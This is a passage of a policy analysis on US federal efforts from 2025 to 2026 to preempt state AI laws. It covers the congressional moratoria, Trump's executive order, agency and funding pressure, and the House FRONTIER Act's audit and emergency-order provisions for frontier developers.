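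The House ban would have even more clearly blocked a state license for frontier models, because the exemption for laws that "streamline licensing" covered only those that made AI easier to adopt. But the ban also exempted laws that carried criminal penalties, which left a large gap. A state that made it a crime to release a frontier model without a license could have argued that its law was exempt. A developer would have answered that Congress could not have meant to exempt harsh state rules while forbidding mild ones. The Senate's June 5 version closed the gap by dropping the criminal exemption, according to *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), a paper for Americans for Responsible Innovation. Alvarez points out that this could also have made it harder for states to prosecute people who make AI-generated child abuse images.

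An ordinary negligence claim is the hardest of the three to classify. If attackers used a carelessly released model to damage a power company's network and the company sued the developer, the company would argue that negligence law applies to everyone and does not regulate AI. It could also cite *Sprietsma*, in which the Supreme Court held that the phrase "a law or regulation" in the boat-safety statute did not cover common-law claims.

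The developer would have had two replies based on the House text. First, the text listed "civil liability" among the requirements that states could not impose on AI, except through general laws that treated comparable systems the same way. A court might have struggled to find anything comparable to a frontier model. Second, the drafters had joined the first three exemptions with "and." Read literally, the text exempted a state law only if it met all three, so negligence law, though general, would not have qualified because its main purpose is not to help AI.

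A court would probably have avoided the literal reading, because it makes the exemption for general laws nearly useless, but opponents had reason not to rely on that. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, told The Markup (2025) that one could reasonably read the bill as sparing state privacy law, but that it would be risky to count on judges to agree. McDermott Will & Emery's *House Budget Reconciliation Bill Would Delay State AI Regulation* also found it unclear whether states could keep applying laws not written for AI. California's suit against OpenAI relies on such laws and could have raised this dispute.

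The five-year text was more favorable to negligence claims. It listed common law among the general laws that states could keep, subject to the burden test, and Arnold and Bullock thought such a general body of law was unlikely to burden AI disproportionately.

| State rule | House text | Five-year Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Incident-reporting duty with civil fines | Unenforceable | Unenforceable in states that took the new money |
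| License for frontier models | Unenforceable, unless a criminal penalty saved it | Unenforceable in states that took the new money |
| Negligence claim | Uncertain, but would probably survive | Would probably survive, after litigation over the burden |

Haykel did the same exercise with laws already in force. An Illinois law against discriminatory uses of AI in hiring and a Utah law on disclosing AI to consumers would probably have been void. A Texas privacy law might have been void too, because it lets people opt out of automated profiling. These laws have little to do with catastrophic risk. A ban that covered only frontier models would not have affected them, and may have attracted fewer opponents.

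### The case for one national rule

The best argument for the moratorium is that one large state's rules on training or testing AI can govern a product that people use everywhere, including people who have no vote in that state. A developer usually trains one model and offers it online to customers in every state, and training a separate version for each state would be expensive. AI models also cross state lines more easily than most products, and the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce.

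Differing state rules also cost small companies more, relative to their size, than large ones. A start-up with ten employees cannot afford lawyers in all 50 states, as Google can. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, called the patchwork of state rules a "complete barrier to entry" in a statement included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, alongside similar ones from manufacturers, retailers and the US Chamber of Commerce. Haykel criticizes the moratorium but accepts that a single federal rule could spare start-ups high compliance costs and help American companies compete abroad.

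Supporters also argued that delay could be dangerous for the country. Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, two prominent advocates of preemption, warned that a growing patchwork of state laws could undermine American innovation as competition with China intensified. If the leading AI companies were Chinese, American states would have little influence over the most capable models, however good their laws were. Other supporters saw the pause as a way to gain time. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called it a compromise that put getting regulation right ahead of getting it quickly.

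Supporters' evidence was weaker than their argument and consisted mostly of bill counts. *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force and nearly 1,000 more proposals pending. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported more than 1,000 AI bills that year and hundreds of laws enacted over several years. The two counts of enacted laws differ widely, perhaps because there is no agreed definition of an AI law.

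Counts like these are a poor measure of conflict, because most bills never pass and a law on election deepfakes does not contradict one on hiring software. The statements the Senate committee collected include no estimate of compliance costs and identify no two state laws that a company could not obey at once. The banks that wanted relief from state rules in 2004 had produced a cost estimate. The start-ups' complaint may still be valid, since two laws can be expensive to follow without contradicting each other. But without cost figures, it is impossible to compare the savings with the protection that people would have lost.

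There was not yet a patchwork of state laws on frontier safety. Supporters of the ban could reasonably reply that a patchwork is easier to prevent than to fix later. Three states passed frontier safety laws within about a year, which partly supports that argument. But the three laws are similar, and their revenue thresholds exempt start-ups from the main duties. Congress could also have protected start-ups by limiting the ban to laws that burden small companies.

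Katie Fry Hester, a Maryland state senator, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus replied to Frazier and Thierer in *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off at the Knees*, accusing them of exaggerating the costs of regulation and playing down the harms of having none. Alvarez doubts the industry's sincerity, because many of the companies that complain about a patchwork of state laws opposed federal privacy bills that would have replaced one. She grants that small companies' worries may have some basis but expects large companies to gain at least as much from preemption.

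The moratorium did not require Congress to write the national rules that supporters said a pause would give it time to write. It would also have removed much of the pressure to write them because, as Hills argued in *Against Preemption*, businesses already free of state laws have little need to ask for a federal one. A pause that ended if Congress missed a deadline would have fitted the supporters' stated purpose better than a fixed ten years. The pause on state chemical rules works this way, ending if the EPA misses its deadline.

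### Murphy v. NCAA and the limits on Congress

Some lawyers doubted that Congress had the power to pass the House ban. They relied mainly on *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a case about sports betting. As *From Preemption to Prohibition* recounts, a 1992 federal law prohibited state-sanctioned sports gambling. The law gave states with a history of casino gambling one year to set up their own sports betting schemes, but New Jersey did not do so. Its voters approved sports betting in 2011, and the legislature legalized it the next year.

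The Supreme Court struck down the federal law. Congress can itself ban sports betting, but it cannot order a state legislature to keep a ban in place. Lawyers call such orders "commandeering." The Court held that forbidding a state to pass a law is commandeering, just as requiring it to pass one is.

The House moratorium commanded states not to enforce certain AI laws and imposed no duty on any AI company. An article in the online journal Tech Policy Press argued that it was probably unconstitutional. Supporters often cited Congress's 1998 ban on state taxes on internet access as a precedent, but the article said some scholars think even this narrow measure would be struck down after *Murphy*. A ban on regulating a vast and poorly defined subject would be harder to defend.

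A post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, argued the opposite. The 1992 law would have required states to keep punishing private people for taking bets. A moratorium would instead stop states from imposing liability on AI companies. It would give the companies a freedom without requiring any state to carry out a federal policy against anyone.

The second argument seems stronger, because the Court looks at what a statute does to private parties more than at how it is worded. In *Murphy*, it approved the Airline Deregulation Act, which is also worded as an order to states, because of the right the Act gives airlines. But Congress kept some federal rules for airlines, whereas the House bill created none for AI developers, which weakens the comparison. The Supreme Court has not decided whether freedom from state law is enough with no accompanying federal regulation.

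An access-only testing law with a ceiling would avoid most of this difficulty. It would regulate developers directly by requiring them to give testers access, and Congress could present the ceiling as a guarantee that developers owed nothing more. Even a slight federal duty would therefore make a ban on state licensing easier to defend in court, although it would add little to public safety.

The moratorium raised a separate problem for laws on a state's own use of AI. Alvarez argues that it would have unconstitutionally stopped legislatures from deciding how their own states' judges use AI. Haykel thought laws on government use were mostly safe from the moratorium because they do not regulate AI in interstate commerce, though a Maine law on facial recognition might have been at risk.

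The Senate version relied instead on Congress's power to attach conditions to federal money that states are free to refuse. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not threaten states with the loss of all their existing Medicaid funds to make them expand the program. A commentary in The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, questioned whether a state's consent would be voluntary if the Commerce Department could withdraw broadband money already granted and return it with new conditions. This objection was weak if Cruz was right that only the new $500 million was at stake, but considerably stronger on Cantwell's reading.

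### The defense bill

Cruz said in September 2025 that the idea was "not at all dead," according to Tech Policy Press. In November, Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republican leaders were looking to put a ban on enforcing state AI laws into the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defense bill every year, so members often attach unrelated measures to it. Unlike the budget bill, it needed 60 votes in the Senate, including some from Democrats.

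Trump backed the plan the next day, calling for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes." But Scalise had released no text, so nobody could tell what the federal standard would contain. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called the proposal a "poison pill," Quinlan reported. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology told Quinlan that the proposal had nothing to do with defense, and he doubted it would pass.

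Congress left the ban out of the final defense bill in December. That month Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, but LawAI points out that the order could not preempt them by itself. While the defense bill was still being negotiated, LawAI had predicted that any new moratorium would need to come with some substantive federal AI policy to have a realistic chance of passing. House members took that approach in 2026, drafting a three-year preemption clause together with federal duties for developers.

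## Executive action against state AI laws, December 2025 to summer 2026

With Congress unwilling to suspend state AI laws, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It directed federal agencies to sue states, withhold money from them and search existing statutes for ways to override their laws. The agencies met only one of the order's four fixed deadlines. By the summer of 2026, the order's clearest effect was on bills that had not yet passed in Republican-led states, where White House pressure worked without a court ruling.

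### What the order told agencies to do

The stated aim of Trump's executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), is to keep the United States dominant in AI through a "minimally burdensome national policy framework." In it, Trump complains that 50 sets of rules are hard on start-ups, that some states make developers build ideological bias into their models, and that some state laws regulate business beyond the state's borders.

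| Task | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: create a task force to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | Created January 9 |
| Commerce Department: publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11 | Missed the deadline; no list by late April |
| Commerce Department: deny some broadband money to states on the list | March 11 | Missed the deadline; states still had no guidance on that money on September 30 |
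| Federal Trade Commission (FTC): explain when federal law overrides state laws that alter AI outputs | March 11 | Proposed a statement on July 1 |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC): consider a national reporting standard for AI models | 90 days after the list | Waiting for the list in late April |
| White House advisers: recommend a preemptive law to Congress | None | Published March 20 |

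The Commerce Department's list of state AI laws would supply targets for lawsuits and determine which states lost money. It had to include at least the laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and those that unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information. California's SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety frameworks, is an obvious candidate for the second group. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that the department had still published nothing six weeks after the list was due.

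The order also required every agency to consider attaching conditions to its discretionary grants. A state could qualify by not passing a conflicting AI law or, if it already had one, by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving the money.

In their legislative recommendation, Trump's advisers could not propose preempting lawful state rules on child safety, on a state's own purchase and use of AI, or on data centers and computing infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. They could add other exceptions later. These limits applied only to the advice to Congress, so the order left the task force free to challenge a child-safety law. The White House said it would not target state laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News.

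### Why an order cannot preempt state law

The Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties priority over state law. An executive order is the president's instruction to federal officials, though it can bind other people when Congress has delegated the necessary power. In his December 2025 order, Trump cited no statute that lets a president cancel state AI laws, and he told agencies to act "consistent with applicable law." California's SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks after he signed the order.

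JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the order with the Airline Deregulation Act and the Clean Air Act, in which Congress itself limited the states. Under the order, the task force can challenge state laws that the Commerce Department refers to it or choose its own targets. In either case, the Justice Department would have to sue, and a judge would have to issue an injunction to block the law. The law firm Crowell & Moring expected state laws to stay in effect during any such suits and considered federal legislation the surest route to a national framework.

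That left the administration with lawsuits, agency action under existing statutes, and conditions on federal money. Each has a legal limit that a new act of Congress could remove.

### Suits over interstate commerce

The order's first suggested ground for a lawsuit is that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over that commerce, and courts have long inferred that states may not obstruct it even where Congress has passed no law. This inferred limit, called the dormant Commerce Clause, mainly stops states from favoring their own businesses over those of other states. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court can also strike down an evenhanded law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

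*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made both kinds of claim harder to win. California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small spaces. Californians buy almost all their pork from other states, so the cost fell mostly on farmers elsewhere. The producers conceded that the law treated California farms and out-of-state farms alike, but argued that a state may not pass a law that in practice controls business outside its borders.

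The Supreme Court rejected that argument, noting that many ordinary state laws affect how companies behave elsewhere. A company usually has to meet a state's rules for the products it sells there. The producers also lost under *Pike*, but only 5–4, and the majority did not agree on the reason. Some justices thought judges could not weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objections to cruelty. Others thought the producers had not shown a large enough burden. Six of the nine justices still accepted that courts may sometimes weigh economic costs against moral concerns.

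*Ross* helps states defend their frontier laws. The Trump administration complains that state laws reach beyond state borders, which is roughly what the pork producers alleged in that case. SB 53 applies equally to developers inside and outside California, and several of the affected companies are based there, so it would be odd to call it protectionist. Publishing a safety framework also changes a developer's business less than rebuilding barns changes a farmer's.

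A state license for frontier models would be more vulnerable to legal challenge. If a developer sells one version nationwide, one large state's refusal to license it might hold up the release everywhere, and a court could find that burden substantial. Safety benefits may also be easier to compare with compliance costs than animal welfare is, because both can involve money and physical harm. That would make a judge more willing to weigh them, but not necessarily to rule for the developer, since preventing an attack on a power grid is a large benefit.

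The legal risk would also depend on which activity requires a license. Requiring a license to offer a model to people in the state resembles California's pork rule, but requiring one for training in another state is riskier, because *Ross* left intact an older decision against a state law that directly regulated transactions with no connection to the state. Congress could settle the matter by authorizing states to license models, since it can permit state laws that the dormant Commerce Clause would otherwise forbid.

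### The Colorado and Minnesota cases

Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the task force in a January memorandum, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). On April 24, the department made its first known move against a state AI law since the order, asking to join a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI had filed two weeks earlier over a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. The department's challenge did not rely on interstate commerce.

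The Colorado law required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems used in areas such as mortgage lending, college admissions and hiring. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It said the law made companies prevent even unintentional differences in outcomes by race or sex, while exempting some deliberate discrimination meant to increase diversity. This argument would not work against a law on catastrophic risk, which does not ask developers to consider race or sex.

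It isn't clear that the task force was involved. Axios asked the department whether the case was part of the task force's work and got no immediate answer (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). In mid-June the Associated Press reported that the White House had given no indication of enforcing the order in court. That is hard to reconcile with the Colorado filing, unless the reporter meant only suits the government had filed itself.

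Colorado also changed its law. The law firm Proskauer (2026) had told employers to prepare for it to take effect on June 30. By July, another firm, Arnold & Porter (2026), called the law "since-revised," while the summary of *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) described Colorado's regulations as already repealed. By either account, much of what the federal government had attacked was gone. The lawsuits may have added to the pressure to change it, but Coloradans had been trying to amend and delay the law before xAI sued.

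In August the Justice Department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on technology that makes fake nude images of people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's views without making the government a party to the case. Neither case involved a state's frontier safety law.

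### What the FTC and FCC could do

A federal agency can preempt state law only within the powers Congress has given it. The FTC has broad power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and in its proposed statement it tries to use that power against state rules on AI outputs.

The theory is that people expect accurate answers from an AI system, so a company that secretly steers the answers toward an ideological goal may be deceiving its customers, even if a state law requires the steering. The FTC (2026) used Colorado's law as its example and argued that federal law overrides the state law by implication wherever the two conflict. Both commissioners voted to publish the proposal and invited comments until July 31.

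The argument's weak point is its reliance on secrecy. If the deception lies in hiding the goal, a company could comply with both state and federal law by telling customers that state law affects its answers, which would remove most of the supposed conflict. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objected in a joint comment that the proposal exceeds the FTC's authority and cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced. It also argued that the First Amendment bars the agency from judging which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that the proposed disclaimers would worsen this problem.

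Steptoe, another law firm, notes that the FTC framed the statement as guidance rather than a rule. Courts may give it little weight on preemption, much as the Supreme Court disregarded the FDA's preamble on drug labels in *Wyeth*. Companies might still change their behavior, since the FTC can investigate them under its announced reading of the law. But even if courts accepted the FTC's theory, it would not affect state frontier laws, because a duty to report accidents or hire an auditor does not change a model's answers to users.

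The order threatened those laws more directly through the FCC. It told the agency's chairman to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Such a standard could limit what SB 53 requires in published frameworks and incident reports without a vote in Congress. It could also require much less than SB 53 does, because the order sets no minimum.

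However, Congress created the FCC to regulate communications by wire and radio, and no statute expressly gives it authority over AI models. The bank regulator that overrode state mortgage laws in 2004 could at least cite a statute about real estate loans. The FCC would have to persuade a court that training or offering a frontier model counts as communications, and in 2024 courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes.

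Disclosure laws face a separate risk under the First Amendment, which limits how far a government can force companies to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and other contested content. SB 53 is easier to defend because it requires information about a product's dangers, and courts are more tolerant of requirements to disclose facts. A developer could still argue that explaining which risks it considers catastrophic forces it to express an opinion.

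### Broadband money

The order used the federal broadband program, BEAD, to threaten states' funding, as Senator Cruz had tried to do the previous summer. It directed the Commerce Department to deny listed states "non-deployment" funds, meaning money for uses other than building networks, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law."

In March the program had $21 billion left for states to spend, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). That month the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs the program, postponed its guidance on how states could use the money and which states might be ineligible.

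In September NTIA assigned some of the money to homes and businesses that still lacked service. It put off guidance on other uses until it knew what that would cost, which one telecommunications expert estimated at $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion. The process could take up to 277 days (Broadband Breakfast, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). If it takes that long, states will not learn what they can do with the rest until June 2027. Senators from both parties were still asking for the guidance at the end of September (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

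A state that lost money over its AI laws would have a good argument against the department. Congress sets the terms of federal grants, and an agency can add only conditions that the statute allows. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed link between broadband money and state AI laws. Courts are cautious about drawing conclusions from rejected proposals, but the vote makes it harder to argue that the older broadband law already allowed such a condition.

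Other broadband conditions have already caused a dispute of this kind. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that California accepted its share in November 2026 but said it still wanted to enforce its net neutrality rules and its requirement that certain phone companies serve everyone. Advocacy groups had urged the state to refuse the $1.4 billion because they feared the conditions would preempt state regulations. A letter from the state's utility regulator did not persuade NTIA, according to the headline of *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026). A condition on AI laws could leave California with the same choice between suing, giving up money and not enforcing its own law.

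### Tennessee and Missouri

The threat to withhold money could influence a legislature before NTIA had written any rule. *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*, an update from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, describes how this worked in spring 2026.

Ken Yager, a Republican state senator in Tennessee, sponsored a bill to regulate both frontier models and companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. On March 24 he told a committee that the bill was dear to his heart and described how chatbots had harmed families. Two weeks later, before a different committee, he supported an amendment that removed the rules on frontier models. MultiState attributes the change to White House intervention, saying the administration objected to California-style safety requirements but let states go ahead with child protection.

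Opponents of a broad AI liability bill in Missouri warned that it could cost the state $900 million in federal broadband money. Legislators could not know whether the bill would make Missouri ineligible, because the Commerce Department had published neither its list of onerous laws nor its funding conditions. The state also could not challenge a funding condition before it was imposed, so a cautious legislator might drop the bill even if the threat would have failed in court.

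MultiState also reports that frontier bills in Nebraska, Florida and Utah stalled or changed after federal pressure. These cases are weaker evidence because most state bills fail anyway, and CSIS found that AI bills with demanding requirements usually failed even before the order. Tennessee is the most persuasive case because the sponsor himself gave up the frontier rules within two weeks.

All five states have Republican governors. Elsewhere the order seems to have discouraged few people. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that state legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Illinois passed its audit requirement almost unanimously, and its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's threat, saying "we're pretty independent." White House pressure therefore made Republican-led states less likely to join California,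 New York and Illinois, but it didn't remove the laws companies already had to follow.

### The March framework

On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress the legislative recommendation the order had called for. According to Proskauer, the framework has seven parts, covering subjects such as data centers and intellectual property. It asks Congress to preempt state rules that impose "undue burdens" and to keep states from regulating AI development at all.

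The phrase "undue burden" comes from the dormant Commerce Clause, but Just Security argues that the White House changed its meaning in two ways. Courts applying *Pike* consider the burden on interstate trade, while the framework concerns the burden on developing and using AI. A state law that slowed AI adoption without obstructing interstate trade could survive under the Constitution and still be preempted. Courts applying *Pike* also weigh the burden against the law's local benefits, but the framework does not mention benefits.

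The second criticism may be too strong. Judges could read "undue" as requiring them to weigh the burden against the benefits, because otherwise the word adds little to "burden." But a company challenging a state license would argue against that reading, and the Supreme Court might not settle the question for years. Congress could avoid the problem by stating in the law that judges must consider safety benefits.

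The framework would also stop states from burdening the use of AI for anything a person could lawfully do without it. This rule is harder to justify when AI changes the activity itself. Any shop may set its own prices, for example, but competitors that feed private data into the same pricing software can coordinate in ways that antitrust law was not written for. Just Security makes a similar point about emotional support, which friends provide lawfully but a chatbot can provide in ways that make people dependent on it.

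The administration argues that states should not regulate AI development because it is "inherently interstate" and has important consequences for foreign policy and national security. The office of Rep. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, published a letter in which House members warned that the United States could lose its lead in AI to the Chinese Communist Party. They accepted that existing general laws already protect consumers from many AI risks and considered a national framework better than a patchwork of state laws.

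These are good reasons for federal involvement in training, especially where a model has military uses. Just Security replies that they show why Congress may regulate AI development but don't show that states may not. The administration would answer that 50 regulators trying to control the same training run would get in one another's way. That answer would be more convincing if the framework gave a federal regulator control of the run, but the only new duties it would impose on developers are to protect children.

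It is also hard to tell where development ends. Just Security asks how a court would classify a law that makes developers report their safety tests without requiring them to run any. The tests happen during development, but the report might come out on the day of release. SB 53 is close to this kind of law, and a developer could argue that all of it regulates development. The line would be even harder to draw for an AI agent that keeps adjusting itself while people use it.

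States could keep their generally applicable laws, such as those on negligence, but the framework would forbid them to penalize developers for a "third party's unlawful conduct involving their models." Suppose attackers used the model from the 30-day example to shut down a power grid. The state could not have required a license for the model, and the developer would argue that the state could not hold it responsible for the attack either. A utility suing the developer would reply that its claim concerned the developer's own carelessness, which ordinary negligence law covers. Congress would need to choose between these readings when drafting the bill.

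Just Security questions whether general laws are an adequate substitute, because companies tell legislatures that existing law already covers AI, then argue in court that it doesn't apply to them. In lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, developers have claimed that product liability law does not cover a chatbot because it is a service rather than a product, and that they owe no duty of care to people who use it for therapy. Courts may reject these defenses, but if they accept them, a state under this framework could not respond by writing a liability rule specifically for AI.

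### The turn to testing in June 2026

Neither the December order nor the March framework provided for government testing of frontier models before release. In June the administration changed course and issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the federal government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

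On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an October article in the national security law publication Lawfare, describes the resulting arrangement as licensing in practice.

Export controls let the Commerce Department restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries and to foreign nationals. A restriction on foreign access can make it hard to offer an AI model online to anyone, even though Congress did not write export controls to approve AI models. The episode qualifies the 30-day example, in which a federal ceiling left neither the states nor the federal government able to stop a release, because federal officials who learned of a serious danger might be able to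 use a law written for another purpose.

Export controls are a poor substitute for a safety license. Officials can decide not to use them, and the law does not require officials to check every frontier model or apply a published safety standard. Officials may also be more concerned about foreign competitors than about danger to people at home. A licensing authority has to approve a model before release, whereas the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw models it already offered.

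The voluntary framework and the export-control order affect state law differently. Developers can refuse testing under the framework without breaking federal law, and the framework gives them no federal rights, so a state rule has nothing to conflict with. A developer would also have difficulty arguing that a state license obstructs the purposes of Congress, as Honda argued about airbags, because Congress did not create the framework.

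An export-control order binds the developer, and no state could authorize a transfer that the order forbids. But lifting the order removes a federal restriction without giving the developer a right to release the model in every state, so a state that still refused a license would probably not be contradicting a federal decision. A developer could still cite the episode as evidence that frontier models are a matter of national security.

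Opponents of state regulation may find the voluntary framework more useful in legislatures than in court. They can tell a state senator that federal experts already examine the most capable models, that the government has shown it will act on a danger, and that a small state agency would only repeat the work. These arguments could persuade legislators who worry about cost or doubt their own expertise. In Congress, sponsors of a preemption bill could also present the bill as protecting an existing federal system rather than leaving a gap in oversight.

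Legislators would have trouble checking these assurances. In November the technology news site The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was withholding details of how the testing worked. Secrecy about a model's weaknesses can be justified, since publishing them could help attackers. But a state would need to know which developers take part and what happens when testers find a danger before deciding that its own license was unnecessary, and withholding that information is harder to justify. Despite the new federal role, Governor Pritzker of Illinois signed the audit law five days after Anthropic's models returned.

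## The House bills of 2026 that traded state authority for federal oversight

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft law that would override some state AI laws and replace them with federal oversight of frontier developers. They introduced part of it in July, with major changes, as the FRONTIER Act. Both texts would make developers disclose how they manage catastrophic risks and submit to outside audits, so neither is an access-only testing law. The July bill would also let the Commerce Department halt a dangerous model, for up to 45 days at first and then for 90 days at a time.

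Obernolte backed the 2025 moratorium and then spent months looking for a Democrat to join a preemption bill, according to *Congress Should Do Something*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI (Bullock, 2026). Trahan said the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had changed the calculation. Neither text has become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists only the July bill's introduction on July 23 and its referral to two House committees.

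### What the June draft required

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* covered many subjects, including AI lessons in schools and notice of layoffs. Its rules for frontier developers closely followed California's SB 53. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish and follow a safety framework. Those with more than $50 million would have had to publish a report on each new model by the day of release and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

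The main addition was a system of independent verification organizations (IVOs), private auditors that the federal government would license. Large developers would have had to hire one within a year of enactment. The IVO would check whether the developer had obeyed the law, as an Illinois auditor will, but it would also judge whether the developer's safeguards were good enough. The draft defined safeguards as good enough if they made a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

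The draft gave nobody the power to stop a release. Bullock found it unclear what would happen if an IVO judged a developer's safeguards inadequate. The draft penalized developers for failing to hire an auditor or hand over records, but it did not clearly penalize them for ignoring the auditor's advice.

Under the draft, testing by the government would have stayed voluntary. Companies could have given information to CAISI, but no federal, state or local government could have used it to regulate the activity it concerned. On testing alone, the draft was weaker than an access-only law, which requires companies to give access.

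Industry and safety groups both objected to parts of the draft. Roll Call reported that the tech trade group NetChoice called the auditing rules aggressive and worried about trade secrets. Preemption also had critics on the right. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, calling it a "non-starter."

### The July bill and its emergency orders

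The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies by revenue and by how much they have spent on AI development over the past three years:

- All frontier developers must publish a report on each new model by the day of release and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- Large developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending, must also publish a safety framework, register with the government and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow the framework.
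- Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must also have an IVO assess whether their safeguards are adequate. The IVO reports at least every six months.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, which SB 53 does not do.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. There are two stages:

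1. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. The Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close to allow it. The order lapses after 45 days at the latest.
2. A final order needs a written finding that sets out the facts. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding on current facts.

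A developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order at that hearing. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and people who willfully violate one face up to 10 years in prison.

Unlike SB 53, the July bill specifically covers help with a "cyber weapon," so the model in the 30-day example would probably count as a catastrophic risk if an attack on a power grid could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An IVO that found the danger imminent would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then hold back the release for about four and a half months before having to renew the order.

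On the ladder of powers, this is a power to delay, since developers can release a model without waiting for an assessment. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which opposed the 2025 moratorium, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that developers would still weigh the benefits and risks of their own models despite a strong incentive to release them. ARI does credit the bill with giving the government a way to halt deployment.

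Outside emergencies, a very large developer might still face no penalty for ignoring its IVO's recommendations. It would have to describe what it had done or planned to do about them, and the IVO would give an opinion on whether that was enough. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but its penalty provisions do not mention those rules.

The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That could prevent a repeat of June's export-control order against Anthropic, unless officials justified a new order on other grounds, such as keeping technology from foreign rivals. The limit would apply only to the federal government.

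### The two preemption clauses

Under the June draft, no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. Development meant everything a developer did to a model before deployment, including training it and deciding whether it was safe enough to deploy. States would have kept their general laws, their common-law remedies and their rules on what happens "upon or after" deployment. The ban and the federal disclosure and audit duties would all have expired after three years.

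No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating," so no court has interpreted it. Bullock expects judges to look at what a state law does rather than how the state words it, and relies on *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could no longer walk, while federal law stopped states from adding to the rules on how slaughterhouses operate. (Bullock describes the pigs as inhumanely raised, which fits the later *Ross* case better.) California argued that it was only regulating sales, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed because the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses." If sales bans were exempt, a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat from those that didn't follow it.

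By the same reasoning, a state could not avoid the June clause by rewriting a rule about training as a ban on selling models trained in violation of that rule. Bullock concludes that the draft would probably have preempted any law that companies could realistically obey only by changing how they develop models. The draft's exemption for rules on deployment makes this less certain, because the Court in *Harris* had no comparable exemption to interpret.

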